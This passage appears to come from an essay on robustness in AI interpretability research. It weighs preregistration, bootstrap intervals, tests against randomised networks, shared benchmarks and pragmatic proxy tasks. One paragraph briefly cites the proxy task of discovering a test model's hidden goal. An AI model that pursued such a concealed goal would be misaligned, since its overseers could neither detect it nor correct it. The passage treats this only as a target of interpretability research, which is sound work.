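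| Bootstrap intervals | Instability that comes from the sample of prompts | Dependence on the ablation or metric |
| Tests against null models | A pattern that the method would also find in a random network | A real pattern whose description changes with the method |
| Shared benchmarks | A method that works only on its inventors' examples | Dependence on the benchmark's own settings |
| Tests of practical use | A stable finding that helps with nothing | Several incompatible explanations that are equally useful |

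Preregistration takes almost no effort and helps most when experiments are cheap and researchers have many choices to make. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, illustrates this with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 specifications, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers record the exact model versions and prompts, as well as the history of pilot tests, such as how many prompts they tried before settling on one.

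Preregistration is harder to enforce in interpretability than in a survey because the network already exists. A researcher can run the experiment in secret, register the successful version, and run it again. Patil and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training new networks after registering their predictions. Somebody also has to read the plan, and Hullman cites an analysis of 201 journal articles in which only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. Hullman also warns that strictly requiring preregistration would penalise exploratory work, which makes up much of machine learning research.

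**A few well-argued specifications** work best when the question already determines most of the choices, as when someone traces the identity of the names in the IOI task. Three justified analyses can then be more informative than thousands that mix several questions, as Auspurg argued in political science. But readers have to trust the person who picked the three.

Bootstrap intervals take almost no extra compute if the researcher saves each connection's score on each prompt. The researcher can then draw 100 new samples of the prompts and average the saved scores for each sample, without running a new search. The intervals are most useful when a claim about particular connections is based on a modest number of prompts.

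**Tests against null models** guard against false positives that agreement between specifications can conceal. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in which interpretability methods found plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

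The proposed test runs the same method on *B* randomised versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. Some versions of the test need no new weights, such as those that shuffle the labels or rotate the activations at random.

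One demonstration in the paper used probes trained to detect whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 randomly reset copies of BERT, probably because the words themselves reveal much of the sentiment. A multiverse analysis that varied only the layer would have found perfect agreement that BERT represents sentiment, and could not have shown that BERT's training had little to do with the result.

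A null test has the opposite weakness, because two incompatible explanations can both beat every random network, as the two accounts of permutation networks could. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this non-identifiability as a deeper problem than sampling error and recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. A multiverse analysis can help find that set.

**Shared benchmarks** are most useful for comparing methods. Aaron Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, provides shared tasks and models for testing methods that find circuits and methods that locate the variables a network uses. This prevents inventors from testing a new method only where it performs well, but it also gives everyone the same arbitrary settings. Researchers who all use one metric will agree more often, even if another metric would have reversed the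 ranking. A small multiverse analysis of the benchmark could check for such reversals, which the benchmark alone cannot detect.

**Tests of practical use** assess a finding by what people can do with it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explain why they gave up the goal of fully reverse engineering networks. They now favour proxy tasks, measurable problems related to AI safety, such as discovering the hidden goal of a test model. They also recommend trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the tasks as a way to ground the research in evidence from today's models.

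This approach works best when the goal is to predict or change behaviour. If a steering vector reliably prevents a harmful answer on new prompts, it may not matter that six other vectors would work equally well. Comparison with a simple baseline can also show that a stable finding is useless, whereas a multiverse analysis would confirm the finding many times.

But a proxy task is another analysis choice. *balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* raises the problem of Goodhart's law, that the more a team optimises its score on a proxy task, the less reliably that score may measure progress toward the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can still produce false discoveries if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty. Success at changing a model's behaviour also would not show a regulator whether the company's explanation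 of that behaviour is correct.

Researchers can combine a small preregistered grid, a bootstrap and a test on randomised networks without much compute. A grid of 48 specifications that includes three metrics needs only 16 searches, because the metrics can share a search. Repeating one of those searches on 20 randomised networks brings the total to 36, and the bootstrap can use saved scores without any more searches. The full grid of 16,384 specifications would need 1,024 searches. The smaller package could miss an unusual combination of choices, but it would also test whether the result is stable across samples of prompts and whether the method finds patterns in random networks, which the full grid might not.
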